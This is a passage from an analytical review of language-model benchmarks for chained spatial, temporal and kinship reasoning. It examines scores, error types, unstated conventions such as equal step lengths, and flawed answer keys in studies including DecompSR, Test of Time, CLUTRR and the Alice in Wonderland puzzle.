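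McPheat and colleagues argue that any failures must come from the models' reasoning, because a solver confirmed every answer. But the solver and the program that generated the questions both assume that every step is the same length, so the solver's perfect score cannot expose the problem. They suggest varying the distances in a future version, which indicates that the equal steps were a deliberate choice. StepGame also uses fixed distances. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) points out that each of its directions has one angle and distance, which gives every question a unique answer but limits the test's complexity.

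Researchers could easily fix this by adding one sentence stating that every direction means one step of equal length. They could also rescore the existing replies, without running any model again, by separating the questions that have one answer from those that do not.

### When o1 declined to answer

The missing rule matters most for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. By ten hops its accuracy was 0.04, well below the 0.125 expected from random guessing. In many cases it replied that the information was insufficient, which the scoring counted as wrong because the answer had to be one of eight directions.

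The five worked examples made o1 more likely to reply in this way. Its score at five hops fell from 0.47 without examples to 0.21 with them. McPheat and colleagues suggest that the examples may have primed the model to express uncertainty. The drop is puzzling if the examples also reveal the unit-step rule, and it shows that o1 did not reliably infer the rule from them.

When a question did not give the step lengths needed to determine the answer, o1's reply was the best one available. It was still a poor response to the prompt as a whole, which listed eight possible relations and gave worked examples with definite answers. A person taking the test would probably guess that the steps were meant to be equal. o1's low scores therefore reflect a failure to infer an unstated convention at least as much as a failure to combine directions, and they do not show that reasoning models cannot follow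 ten directions.

### Errors on one axis

Many wrong answers on DecompSR are half right, such as "right" in place of "upper-right". *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so they could not write out steps. On chains of positions, wrong answers often kept one axis and dropped the other, although the paper gives no count. Qwen2.5-7B answered about half of the English questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

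An error on one axis could mean that a model combined the left–right facts and dropped the others, but an unstated step length would produce the same error. In the printed sample question, B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C, and E is right of D. E must be behind A, but whether it is also to the left or right depends on how the distance between A and B compares with the distance between D and E. Three of the four answer options therefore fit the facts, and plain "behind" is the one correct answer only if those distances are equal. GPT-4's answer of "north-east" instead of "north-west" on the 2024 prompt about Ken needs a different explanation, because the distances there could not turn west into east.

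The same study also includes questions about direction. In a typical one, a person facing north turns right, left, around and right again. Each turn has exactly one result, so the person must end up facing west, whatever the distances. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 23% and 28% across English, Chinese and Arabic, no better than guessing. These scores are better evidence of a failure to combine steps than the results on the position questions, but the models were small and answered immediately. An and colleagues did not test whether the models could handle a single turn, so the models may also have misread the questions.

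The other model, Llama-3-8B, scored too low for its results to measure spatial ability. It got between 0% and 4% right on all three types of task, while choosing randomly among the four letters would get about 25% right. A fault in the answer format or the scoring is a more likely explanation than the model systematically choosing wrong letters.

An and colleagues also looked for spatial information inside the networks using linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal numbers. For relative position, the best probe on the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B used a middle layer and explained about 37% of the variation. The signal faded towards the final layers. For the direction a person was facing, probes recovered practically nothing. This fits the near-chance scores on turns, though the information could be present in a form a linear probe cannot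 detect.

### Compass directions and newer models

Models can get directions wrong even when the chain of inference is short. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) tested models on two sets of questions. The first mainly tested geographical knowledge. The second used templates that described a person's situation and asked for the correct compass direction, varying how the person travelled and whether the text used "I", "you" or a third person. Models did well on the first set, but none was reliable on the second, even with randomness set to the minimum. Evidently, models can know facts about compass directions without being able to reliably work one out from a described scene. A 2025 follow-up with the same main title extended the test to 28 models.

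Orientation also caused errors in *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), a set of text-based tasks about movement and block structures on grids. GPT-4o lost track of the traveller's orientation when instructions used "left" and "right" relative to the traveller, especially in longer sequences. In one reply, it had the traveller facing the opposite way after a 90-degree clockwise turn. It handled the same turn correctly in shorter sequences, so a missing rule does not fully explain the error.

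Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, handled both changing orientation and block structures well. It did worse on a task that combined them, in which it had to follow directions and then work out where two structures stood relative to each other. The overlap between its answers and the correct layout was 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. It sometimes confused similar shapes or mixed up forward and backward. This three-dimensional task is very different from a two-sentence prompt, so the score is weak evidence of whether Gemini would fail on one.

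Tests with pictures give some idea of how other recent models handle combined spatial conditions. In *MultihopSpatial*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked 37 models questions about photographs, such as which object of a certain kind is furthest away on the right. Each "hop" in these questions is a condition that narrows the choice, not a step in a chain from A to B to C. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 80% with one condition, 59% with two and 55% with three. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored about 71%, 57% and 46%.

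By this yardstick, Gemini should score 64% and 51%, and GPT-5.2 should score 50% and 36%. Only Gemini's score with two conditions is lower than predicted. The comparison favors the models, because the questions had four options and a model could still guess correctly after a failed step. Even so, these results show little sign of the sudden drop in accuracy that DecompSR found at the second step. Much of the difficulty was already present with a single condition.

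A fair test of current models on short text prompts would need varied scenes as well as stated distances. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) criticises earlier text-only tests for relying on flat, abstract grids or worlds with little variety, and for not distinguishing spatial reasoning from matching familiar word patterns. Simple grids do, however, make it easy to check whether a question has a single answer. Researchers can drop the unit-step assumption if they ask for every possible relation, as QSTRBench does for directions and for regions that overlap or contain one another.

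## Where do chains of dates, ages and events go wrong?

Models make mistakes on chains of dates, ages and events. Their answers about directions often keep one axis and lose the other, but this can't happen with dates because time has only one dimension. Errors about time are harder to compare because researchers use "temporal reasoning" for at least three tasks: calculating with dates and ages, ordering events, and working out how events relate to stretches of time.

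### Arithmetic, order and intervals

An arithmetic question in *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) gives Stella's date of birth as 16 December 1999 and William's as 3 October 2000, and asks how old Stella was in days when William was 400 days old. William is 292 days younger, so the answer is 692. A model that forgets that 2000 was a leap year gets 691, and one that subtracts the gap instead of adding it gets 108. Models do make both kinds of mistake. When asked for the number of months from 11 February to 11 October 2002, they sometimes answered four, the distance from October to the following February, instead of eight.

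A model can put two events in order without calculating the time between them. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of whether the telephone or powered flight came first. The telephone dates from 1876 and powered flight from 1903, so the telephone came first. A model can fail because it hasn't learned one of the dates, or it can have learned both and still name the wrong event.

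Interval questions involve events that last for a period of time. For example, if A is after C and B is during C, then A must be after B, because B ends before C does and C ends before A starts. A typical mistake is to put an event on the wrong side of a boundary. When Yu and colleagues asked for a major war between the unification of Germany and the start of the First World War, one model named the Franco-Prussian War, which began before unification.

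These categories of question may not match separate abilities inside a model. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on either date arithmetic or questions about order and meaning. Scores rose by 7 to 23 points on the dataset used for training, but changed by only −3 to +1 points on a different dataset meant to test the same category. The models may have learned little more than the patterns and answer format of their training dataset, so the result does not rule out a shared skill. Still, a score on one temporal benchmark is a poor predictor of the score on another.

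### Test of Time and its successors

Test of Time has two parts. The first has 2,800 questions about invented facts, with codes such as E69 and R17 replacing the names of people and relations so that a model cannot rely on memory. The second has 1,850 arithmetic questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some question types in 2024.

| What the question asks for | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
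|---|---|---|---|
| When a relation began or ended | 90 | 89 | 93 |
| Who held a relation in a given year | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Who came immediately before or after someone | 53 | 55 | 53 |
| Everyone who held a relation, in order | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| A date some days or weeks away | 59 | 76 | 71 |
| A calculation across time zones | 74 | 88 | 90 |
| The time between two dates | 15 | 16 | 14 |

The first two rows each require only one fact, but in the second the model must also place a year such as 1932 within a stated period. Scores in that row are 21 to 43 points lower, so much of the difficulty arises before the model has to combine any facts.

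The low scores on ordered lists are partly due to omissions. GPT-4 left out some of the people in about half of its lists, which makes an answer wrong even if the rest are in the right order.

On duration questions, the most common error was being off by exactly one day. These errors made up about 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 25% of Gemini's. Counting them as correct would raise each model's accuracy to only about a third.

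When a list of dates includes familiar names, a model may remember the answer instead of working it out from the list. Fatemi and colleagues listed the dates of Chelsea's football managers and asked Gemini Advanced who came before Mauricio Pochettino. It correctly named Frank Lampard, who had returned for a short second spell. When codes replaced the names, it picked the manager before that spell, as if it had overlooked Lampard's return. This is a single pair of replies, so the difference could also be due to chance.

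The prompts for the invented-fact questions can be long. In the densest networks of relations, a prompt contained 620 facts on average, and GPT-4 answered 40% of the questions correctly. In the sparsest, with about 25 facts, it answered 92% correctly. *REMem* (2026), a paper on memory systems for language models, suggests that most of the difficulty is in finding the relevant facts. GPT-5-chat scored 99.0% on this part of the test when it could retrieve facts in several rounds, while no method that put all the facts in the prompt passed 90%. Similarly, in DecompSR's shuffled stories, o4-mini found it far harder to find the next link than to follow it.

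The newest scores on Test of Time, from November 2026, cover only small models. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) reports 66.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 32.0% for GPT-5 Nano and between 5.5% and 27.4% for four open models. The official scoring program marks an answer wrong if it cannot parse the format, so these scores reflect formatting as well as arithmetic. GPT-5 Nano's 32% looks especially doubtful because the model scored 77% on the paper's own questions about clocks and calendars, compared with 57% for Flash-Lite.

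Those questions focus on irregularities in civil time. When the clocks go forward in spring, for instance, one minute after 1:59 a.m. can be 3:00 a.m. Each question takes only one step, so a wrong answer usually means the model didn't know the rule or didn't apply it. A model could also get better at formatting its answers without getting better at calculating them. Restating the required format raised the share of well-formed answers from Phi-4, an open model, from 75% to 98%, but its accuracy fell from 41% to 36%.

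A better test of composition would make one calculation depend on another, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) builds such questions from pairs of Test of Time items. In one example, the first item is the question about months, whose answer is 8, and the second concerns a driving licence that expires on 18 May 2017 and can be renewed 117 days in advance. In the combined prompt, the model must add 109 to its first answer and use the result as the number of days. A model that answers 8 gets 117 and can work out the correct date, 21 January. A model that answers 4 gets 113 and arrives at 25 January, even if its second calculation is correct. The combined score should therefore fall even for a model with no special difficulty in composition, as the p^k yardstick predicts.

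### Missing dates or missed inferences?

When a model has to recall facts from memory, not knowing them can greatly reduce its accuracy. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, asked models for every date that met several conditions. A simple puzzle might ask for each Friday the 13th in the year the Berlin Wall fell, and the answers would be 13 January and 13 October 1989. A second version of each puzzle stated the dates, so "the year the Berlin Wall fell" would become "1989".

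GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the 600 original puzzles and 84.7% of the spelled-out ones. GPT-5 Nano went from 15.8% to 60.2%. Spelling out the puzzles thus removed more than half of GPT-5's errors without changing the conditions it had to combine. Its remaining errors, on about 15% of the puzzles, could come from combining the conditions badly or from calendar work, such as finding the weekday of a given date. For comparison, one of the researchers, using a web browser, solved about 80% of a sample of 30 original puzzles.

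Ordering alone is easier for models that reason at length. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) asked models to sort events and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was in order. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking made no errors at any list length. GPT-5 at minimal effort, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 without extended thinking got worse quickly as the lists grew. The comparison between Claude's two settings is the most informative because the same model, which presumably knew the same dates, was used in both.

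### Two gates before a failure counts

Yu and colleagues tried to rule out missing knowledge one question at a time. Before a wrong final answer counts as a failure to compose, the model must pass two gates:

1. It must give each fact correctly and consistently across several paraphrases of the question.
2. It must answer each sub-question correctly on its own.

Among questions that pass both the sub-question gate and the paraphrase gate, the failure rate is the share the model gets wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of multi-hop questions a model gets wrong even though it answers every single-hop part correctly, and work on it uses only the sub-question gate. Without the paraphrase gate, failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, so a modest part of what looks like failed composition is unstable knowledge.

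The test has 390 questions, built from 79 dated historical facts:

- 30 ask which of two events came first, with the events always more than 50 years apart.
- 90 ask for a ranking of several events from earliest to latest.
- 90 ask which events came after or before a reference event.
- 180 ask which of several events fell between two others.

The last three types involve at least four facts, and the longest questions involve 11. The model recalls each date separately and then compares them, rather than using one fact to find the next, so the test measures how well the model uses facts together more than it measures strict composition.

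Three small open models recalled the facts about equally well but performed differently on questions that combine two facts. The table also includes a larger companion set of short questions built from facts that several of the models recalled.

| Model | Facts given consistently | Failures with two facts | Failures on the companion set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88% | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0 of 360 (0%) |
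| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 3 of 25 (12%) | 39 of 360 (11%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88% | 9 of 19 (47%) | 59 of 360 (16%) |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the 47-point gap between Qwen3, which learned to reason through rewards for correct answers, and DeepHermes-3, which learned by imitating written reasoning. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 0 of 17 and 3 of 25 could easily be. On the companion set, DeepHermes-3 failed about a third as often. Its 47% failure rate is about what guessing would produce on a two-option question, and it would be odd for a model that knew both dates to do no better. Refusals or scoring problems may account for some of the nine errors.

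Failures became common on longer questions. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 70% of questions in the four-fact group and 81% in the eight-fact group. The four-fact group includes interval questions with seven facts, and the eight-fact group includes some with 11.

The type of question mattered as much as its length. In the four-fact group, Qwen3 failed on 5 of 13 questions about what came before or after an event, 7 of 17 about intervals and 13 of 14 rankings. The answer format partly explains the 54-point gap in failure rate between rankings and before-or-after questions, because four events have 24 possible orders and a single swap makes the whole ranking wrong.

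When Qwen3 could reason for up to about 16,000 tokens, rather than the one to four sentences allowed by the standard prompt, it corrected 23 of 32 failures (72%). Its failure rate dropped to 4% on rankings but was still 53% on questions about what came before or after an event. A model that can sort several events correctly should also be able to compare the same kind of dates with one reference event, so it is worth checking whether those questions or their scoring may be flawed.

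Training also helped. After reinforcement learning on two-fact and four-fact questions, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 70% to about 25%, but its performance on eight-fact questions improved little. Adding eight-fact questions to the training cut the failure rate on those from 81% to 36%. Yu and colleagues conclude that models improve mainly on the lengths they are trained on. A simpler explanation may be that the models were tested on the same questions they were trained on, since the training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly the numbers the benchmark has at the lengths used in training.

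### Which failures are genuine?

Yu and colleagues also sorted 251 apparent failures by cause. These came from the companion set and a further set that mixed history with science, not from the 390 main questions. They attributed 70 to scoring or format and classed the other 181 as genuine. In 88 of the genuine failures, the model confused the order or the interval boundaries. In 31 it gave the wrong type of answer, in 27 it refused unnecessarily, in 25 it lost track of an intermediate item, and in 10 it attached a fact to the wrong thing.

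The printed examples cast doubt on the count. One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3 correctly answered Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, but the only accepted answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another asks for an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb, and the expected answer is the French Revolution, which happened long before both. A third asks what happened before "the Panama Canal, the California Gold Rush or the Louisiana Purchase". DeepHermes-3 answered the American Revolutionary War, which came before all three, but was marked wrong because the expected answer was the Gold Rush.

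Only two of the five examples are clear errors by the model: the one about the Franco-Prussian War, and a refusal to say whether the discovery of penicillin or the end of the First World War came first. Five examples are too few to establish how many of the 181 failures are not real errors, but these five were chosen to illustrate genuine failure.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, marked the answers. In a check of 225 answers, it accepted only 57% of those that a human judge considered correct, and 24% of the correct ones from Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues deliberately included many disputed cases in this check, so these percentages can't be used to correct the main results. But because Gemini rejected correct answers, the true failure rates are probably lower than the published ones, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that some groups contain very few questions. They tested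 only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

To test composition without relying on memory, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer 165 questions about invented families, places and quantities, with all the facts in the prompt. Only 36 questions passed the sub-question gate. The researchers report that the model failed on 32 of these (89%) and conclude that the difficulty lies in combining facts, not in looking them up.

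The published figures do not support that conclusion. The failures listed for each type of question add up to 28, not 32. More seriously, the model answered 97% of the 33 questions about eastward chains correctly, which leaves one error, yet the paper counts 11 failures among the 12 that passed the gate. The northward questions have the same problem, with two errors overall but five counted failures. Both rows would make sense if the paper had listed successes as failures by mistake. If so, the model combined the supplied directions almost perfectly, and a general breakdown would appear only in the questions about quantities, all of which it got wrong.

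### Reasoning models on networks of intervals

In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (July 2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues test models on events labelled with letters rather than historical events. Models receive facts such as "A after C" and "B during C" and must answer questions such as "Is A after B?" The prompt defines all 13 interval relations, and the benchmark includes only pairs of events for which the facts imply a single relation, so every question has one correct answer.

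A question's difficulty is the number of events raised to the power 1.75, multiplied by the average weight of the stated relations. "Equals" has a weight of 0.8, "before" 1.0, "meets" 1.1, "starts" and "finishes" 1.5, and "overlaps" and "during" 2.0. Converse relations have the same weight. The example with A, B and C scores 3^1.75 × 1.5, or about 10, which is the easiest of six levels. Questions at the hardest level, 185, have 16 events and about 60 facts. Each level has 200 questions.

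The formula measures the whole network, not the number of hops to the answer. Two events in a large network may share a neighbour that determines their relation in two hops, so the benchmark cannot show how accuracy changes with k.

Models also had to write out their reasoning as a list of relations. The main score counts an answer only if it is correct and a solver accepts every step. The table gives percentages averaged over the six levels, and the last column adds up the two kinds of correct answer. The "Distill" models are smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

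| Model | Correct, all steps accepted | Correct, some step rejected | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 13.9 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8 | 12.2 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5 | 7.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.8 | 19.9 | 78.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4 | 26.0 | 71.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41.1 | 28.0 | 69.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.1 | 23.8 | 52.8 |
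| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.4 | 17.8 | 35.2 |

Zhou and colleagues call the middle group "spurious guessing". Lucky answers are possible, because the pool they draw questions from has 12 "no" answers for every "yes". But the solver is also strict. If the facts allow either "before" or "meets" and the model writes only "before", the step fails, even when the final answer does not depend on the difference.

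At the easiest level, with three events and two facts, GPT-5-mini answered 98% of questions correctly, and the solver accepted all its steps in 93.5%. Qwen-7B answered only 62% correctly. Short interval problems are therefore still hard for some small reasoning models, but a stronger one gets nearly all of them right.

A limit of 8,192 tokens per reply explains much of the decline at the hardest level, at least for DeepSeek-R1. Its main score dropped to 60.5%, but 74 of its 200 replies reached the limit. Of the other 126, 125 had the correct final answer.

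Zhou and colleagues distinguish three classes of error in replies with a readable format. In a direct inference error, the model draws a conclusion that does not follow from the facts. This was the largest class for every model, from 50% of errors for Qwen-7B to 97% for Gemini. In stagnation (3% to 18% of errors), the model restates the given facts at length without getting closer to the answer. The remaining errors (0% to 32%) involve events or relations that the prompt did not define.

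The name for this last class, hallucination, is partly misleading. In the printed example, GPT-5-mini wrote that "Cs" is "less_than" "Gs", and the benchmark counts these as invented terms. But the prompt uses s for the start of an interval, so the step means that C starts before G. Comparing start and end points is a standard way to solve such problems. The model's mistake was writing the comparison in a form the answer format did not allow.

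## Where do chains of family and other relations go wrong?

Many of the mistakes models make on family chains come from misreading the story, answering about the wrong relative, or failing to count the person they started from, rather than from combining the relations incorrectly. In tests from September 2026, the three best of four models answered 97% to 98% of short, plainly worded family questions correctly without writing out any steps. Longer stories are still difficult. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 answered incorrectly on about 40% of stories with eight to ten facts.

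### What makes family relations hard to combine?

The converse of "mother of" can be "son of" or "daughter of", depending on the child's sex, whereas the converse of "before" is always "after". The name of the final relation in a chain also depends on a person's sex, which a story may reveal only through a pronoun or a first name.

Many family terms can also fit more than one person. An uncle may be a mother's brother, a father's brother or an aunt's husband. Some chains can lead back to the person they started with. For example, a woman's brother's sister may be another sister or the woman herself.

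Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, give an example with three facts: Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother, and Jim is Boyd's son. We can work out how Brett is related to Jim in four steps:

1. Brett is a parent of Frank, and Frank and Boyd are brothers, so Brett is a parent of Boyd. This assumes that brothers share both parents.
2. Jim is Boyd's son, so Boyd is a parent of Jim.
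3. A parent of a parent is a grandparent, so Brett is a grandparent of Jim.
4. Brett is a father and therefore male, so he is Jim's grandfather.

The order of the steps matters. Someone who starts with the last two facts will conclude that Frank is Jim's uncle, which is true but less informative than the facts themselves. If they remember only that conclusion, they can no longer be sure that Brett is Jim's grandfather, because an uncle may be an aunt's husband, whose father would not be Jim's grandfather.

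### Short stories for training, long ones for testing

CLUTRR is a benchmark of such stories. A program generates a random family, picks a relation between two members as the answer, and works backwards to a chain of k facts that implies it. Crowd workers turned chains of one to three facts into 6,016 short passages, which the program joins into longer stories. In the story about Brett, Frank goes to the park with his father and phones his brother because he wants to go out for beers. A solver therefore has to extract the facts from everyday prose before combining them.

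Sinha and colleagues trained small neural networks and early language models on stories with either two to three facts or two to four, then tested them on stories with up to ten. All of them got worse as the stories got longer. On stories of two and three facts, a network that received the family relations directly as a graph scored 100%, while the best model that read the text scored 67%. The models that read text became competitive when the training and test stories used the same passages, so much of their difficulty had come from unfamiliar sentences.

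Crowd workers also found the stories hard, answering 85% of two-fact stories correctly, 77% of three-fact stories and 48% of four-fact stories. They had up to 30 minutes but took an average of 83 seconds, so haste probably caused many of their mistakes. Trained annotators with unlimited time got every answer right, taking about six minutes per story.

Early large language models struggled partly because their prompts did not specify which answers were acceptable. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) reports that the largest models scored above 50% on CLUTRR only when the prompt listed the candidate answers.

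### Do current models misread the stories or fail to combine the facts?

Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, tested newer models on CLUTRR in two ways. The model either wrote out its reasoning and answered by itself, or only extracted the facts, which a program then combined using kinship rules. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and method | 2–3 facts | 4–5 facts | 6–7 facts | 8–10 facts |
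|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 | 78 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 with program | 93 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 87 | 74 | 65 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with program | 89 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B alone | 57 | 44 | 26 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B with program | 75 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

The program fixed only about a third of GPT-5.4's errors on the shortest stories and a quarter on the longest, which suggests that combining facts was not the model's main problem. The small Qwen model gained much more, so combining facts was a bigger problem for it.

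The comparison doesn't fully separate errors in reading from errors in combining, because one missed fact can leave the program without a path between the two people, whereas a model might still guess the answer. Chen and Ma also checked each step of the model's own reasoning against the rules, corrected any that broke them and let the model continue from there. This raised GPT-5.4's score on the longest stories to 75%, which suggests that wrong steps caused more of its errors than the program's results alone imply.

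The checker sorted wrong steps into four types: applying the wrong rule, failing to take a converse, giving the answer in the wrong direction, and using a fact that was not in the story. Two of these types are mistakes about direction, as were many of the errors on the 2024 prompts.

GPT-5.4's decline on longer stories is close to what the p^k yardstick predicts. Its score on stories with two or three facts implies a success rate of about 95.5% per fact. At that rate, it should score about 81%, 74% and 66% on the three longer groups, slightly above the actual 78%, 68% and 60%. Accuracy doesn't collapse suddenly, but the test has no one-fact stories, so it can't show whether accuracy drops when the model first has to combine facts.

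Some of the remaining errors may come from CLUTRR's rules rather than from the models. The paper lists 16 rules, and at least two of them give one answer where the facts allow several. One rule makes the uncle of a woman's child her brother, although he could be her husband's brother. Another makes the child's grandfather the woman's father, although he could be her father-in-law. These conventions are built into the program, but a model has to infer them. This may explain part of the program's advantage, just as DecompSR's solver benefited from having the length of each step.

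*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) provides more evidence that reading the story is a large part of the problem. Mohsenvand built a small network that learns to combine relations. When it received each family as a graph, it got 1,039 of 1,048 test stories right, and the nine it missed were stories where CLUTRR's own rules lead to two different answers. When Qwen2.5-7B had to extract the relations from the text, accuracy fell to between 35% and 67%, depending on the method. Qwen identified 89% of the stated relations correctly, but it also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story did not relate.

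Mohsenvand also quotes scores for larger models from *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-4o scored between 58% and 62% without hand-written rules, and 68% when a solver applied expert-written rules to the facts the model had extracted. GPT-5 scored 73% when asked directly.

Combining facts can still be the main obstacle when the sentences are simple and numerous. Mohsenvand gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and asked whether one person was an ancestor of another. The model read 24,190 of 24,192 sentences correctly when it saw them one at a time. But when it had to answer yes or no by itself, it did no better than chance on lists of 64 or more statements. The model is small and older, worked without written steps, and had to find the relevant facts as well as combine them.

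### Familiar words and invented ones

Stating facts briefly and plainly removes most of the difficulty of reading them. For *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) wrote 500 small family problems in two versions. In one, the prompt states that Julia is female, that Julia and Ben are siblings, and that Ben is Eric's parent, then asks how Julia is related to Eric. The answer is "aunt". The other version replaces the words for the relations with nonsense words and defines each one, for example "nuk (x,y) means x is a parent of y".

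The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models replied immediately and when they could use up to 512 tokens of reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary words, no reasoning | Nonsense words, no reasoning | Ordinary words, reasoning | Nonsense words, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
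| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Three of the four models could clearly combine short family relations without writing out steps, at least in familiar words. Qwen3.8-27B scored low partly because it often gave answers outside the accepted list, such as "grandchild" where the test required "grandson" or "granddaughter".

The nonsense words made all four models less accurate, although the facts and answers stayed the same. A model may be able to combine "parent" and "sibling" but fail to translate "nuk" first. The nonsense prompts were also longer and looked more like computer code, so the drop can't be attributed to vocabulary alone. The gap almost disappeared with enough reasoning.

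In one of Pashby's examples, models answered about the wrong person. Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and Adam is male, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models got this right when the problem used ordinary words, but when it used nonsense words, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin rather than Iris. The 2024 models may have made a similar mistake when they said Bef's grandchild was Aig's.

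Reasoning also helped earlier models with family relations. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning version, R1, using F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a model finds every correct pair of people and adds no wrong ones. In families of ten, R1 scored 0.98 on identifying aunts and V3 scored 0.20. R1 scored only 0.39 on identifying a father's aunts, which requires a longer chain. In families of 40, both models scored exactly zero on both tasks. R1 had still scored 0.83 on aunts in families of 20, so its zero seems more likely to come from incomplete or unusable output than from suddenly being unable to recognise an aunt.

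### Six kinds of relation in five languages

The Multilingual Composition Relation benchmark, or MCR, covers a wider range of relations. Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Model is not a (Multilingual) Compositional Relation Reasoner*, wrote more than 1,500 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese and used machine translation for French, Japanese and Korean. A question can belong to more than one of the six categories:

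- positional (347 questions), such as where one star lies relative to another;
- comparative (325), such as which of two inventions came earlier;
- personal (333), mainly family relations and job titles;
- mathematical (326), such as whether two lines are parallel;
- identity (242), where two things turn out to be the same in some respect;
- other (307), such as whether one event can happen without another.

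The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each language. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model and prompt | English | French | Chinese | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 61 | 58 | 53 | 48 | 46 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 75 | 70 | 68 | 62 | 60 |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 46 | 43 | 43 | 40 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B, step by step | 37 | 35 | 34 | 28 | 31 |
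| Llama 2 7B, step by step | 28 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 23 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because all the models date from 2023 or earlier. The logic is the same in every language, so GPT-4's lower scores in Japanese and Korean must have another cause, such as weaker reading of those languages or poor translations.

GPT-4 did worst on personal relations when it reasoned in English, and the other models did worst on identity. In one identity question, April and June each had 5 millilitres more rain than May, so they had the same amount. A model that adds the two differences gets 10 millilitres, the same kind of mistake as in the 2024 prompt about Jan and John.

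GPT-4's weakness on personal relations is harder to interpret, because the category's main printed example has a wrong answer key. Mary is William's wife and May is Mary's daughter, yet the keyed answer is that May might be William's aunt, even though "daughter" is an option and clearly the best answer. The researchers discarded a question only if both people who checked it got it wrong, so other faulty questions may have survived.

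Zhao and Zhang also tested whether ChatGPT knew the definitions it needed. They compared questions such as "Is my brother's son my nephew?" with questions about chains of named relatives. As the number of relations grew, accuracy fell more steeply on the named chains. The model might have known the definitions but been unable to apply them, though at least part of the difference could come from the format of the questions. The definition questions had three options, and the printed examples all have the answer "yes". The chain questions had four to six options, with more for longer chains, so guessing became less likely to succeed as the chains grew.

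Comparisons such as "taller than" are simpler than family relations because they follow the same composition table as "before" and "after". Psychologists call questions with two such comparisons three-term series problems. People also make mistakes on these problems and tend to find words such as "shorter" and "worse" harder than "taller" and "better", so an occasional error by a model is not evidence of a failure unique to models. CLUTRR's crowd workers got 15% of two-fact family stories wrong.

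### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The best-known family puzzle for language models is even shorter. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. If all the children share the same parents, each brother's sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1. The number of brothers does not affect the answer, provided there is at least one.

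The researchers tested four versions of the question with three styles of prompt, at least 30 times per combination. GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B were the only others to reach 30%, and Llama 2's correct answers came almost entirely from one version of the question. Most models scored below 20%, and some never gave a correct answer.

The most common wrong answer was M, which leaves out Alice. A model would make this mistake if it assumed that Alice's brother's sister is always Alice's sister, when she could be Alice herself. CLUTRR has a similar rule, that a sibling's sibling is a sibling, which works there because its questions are about two different people.

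Three control questions tested the parts of the problem separately:

- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

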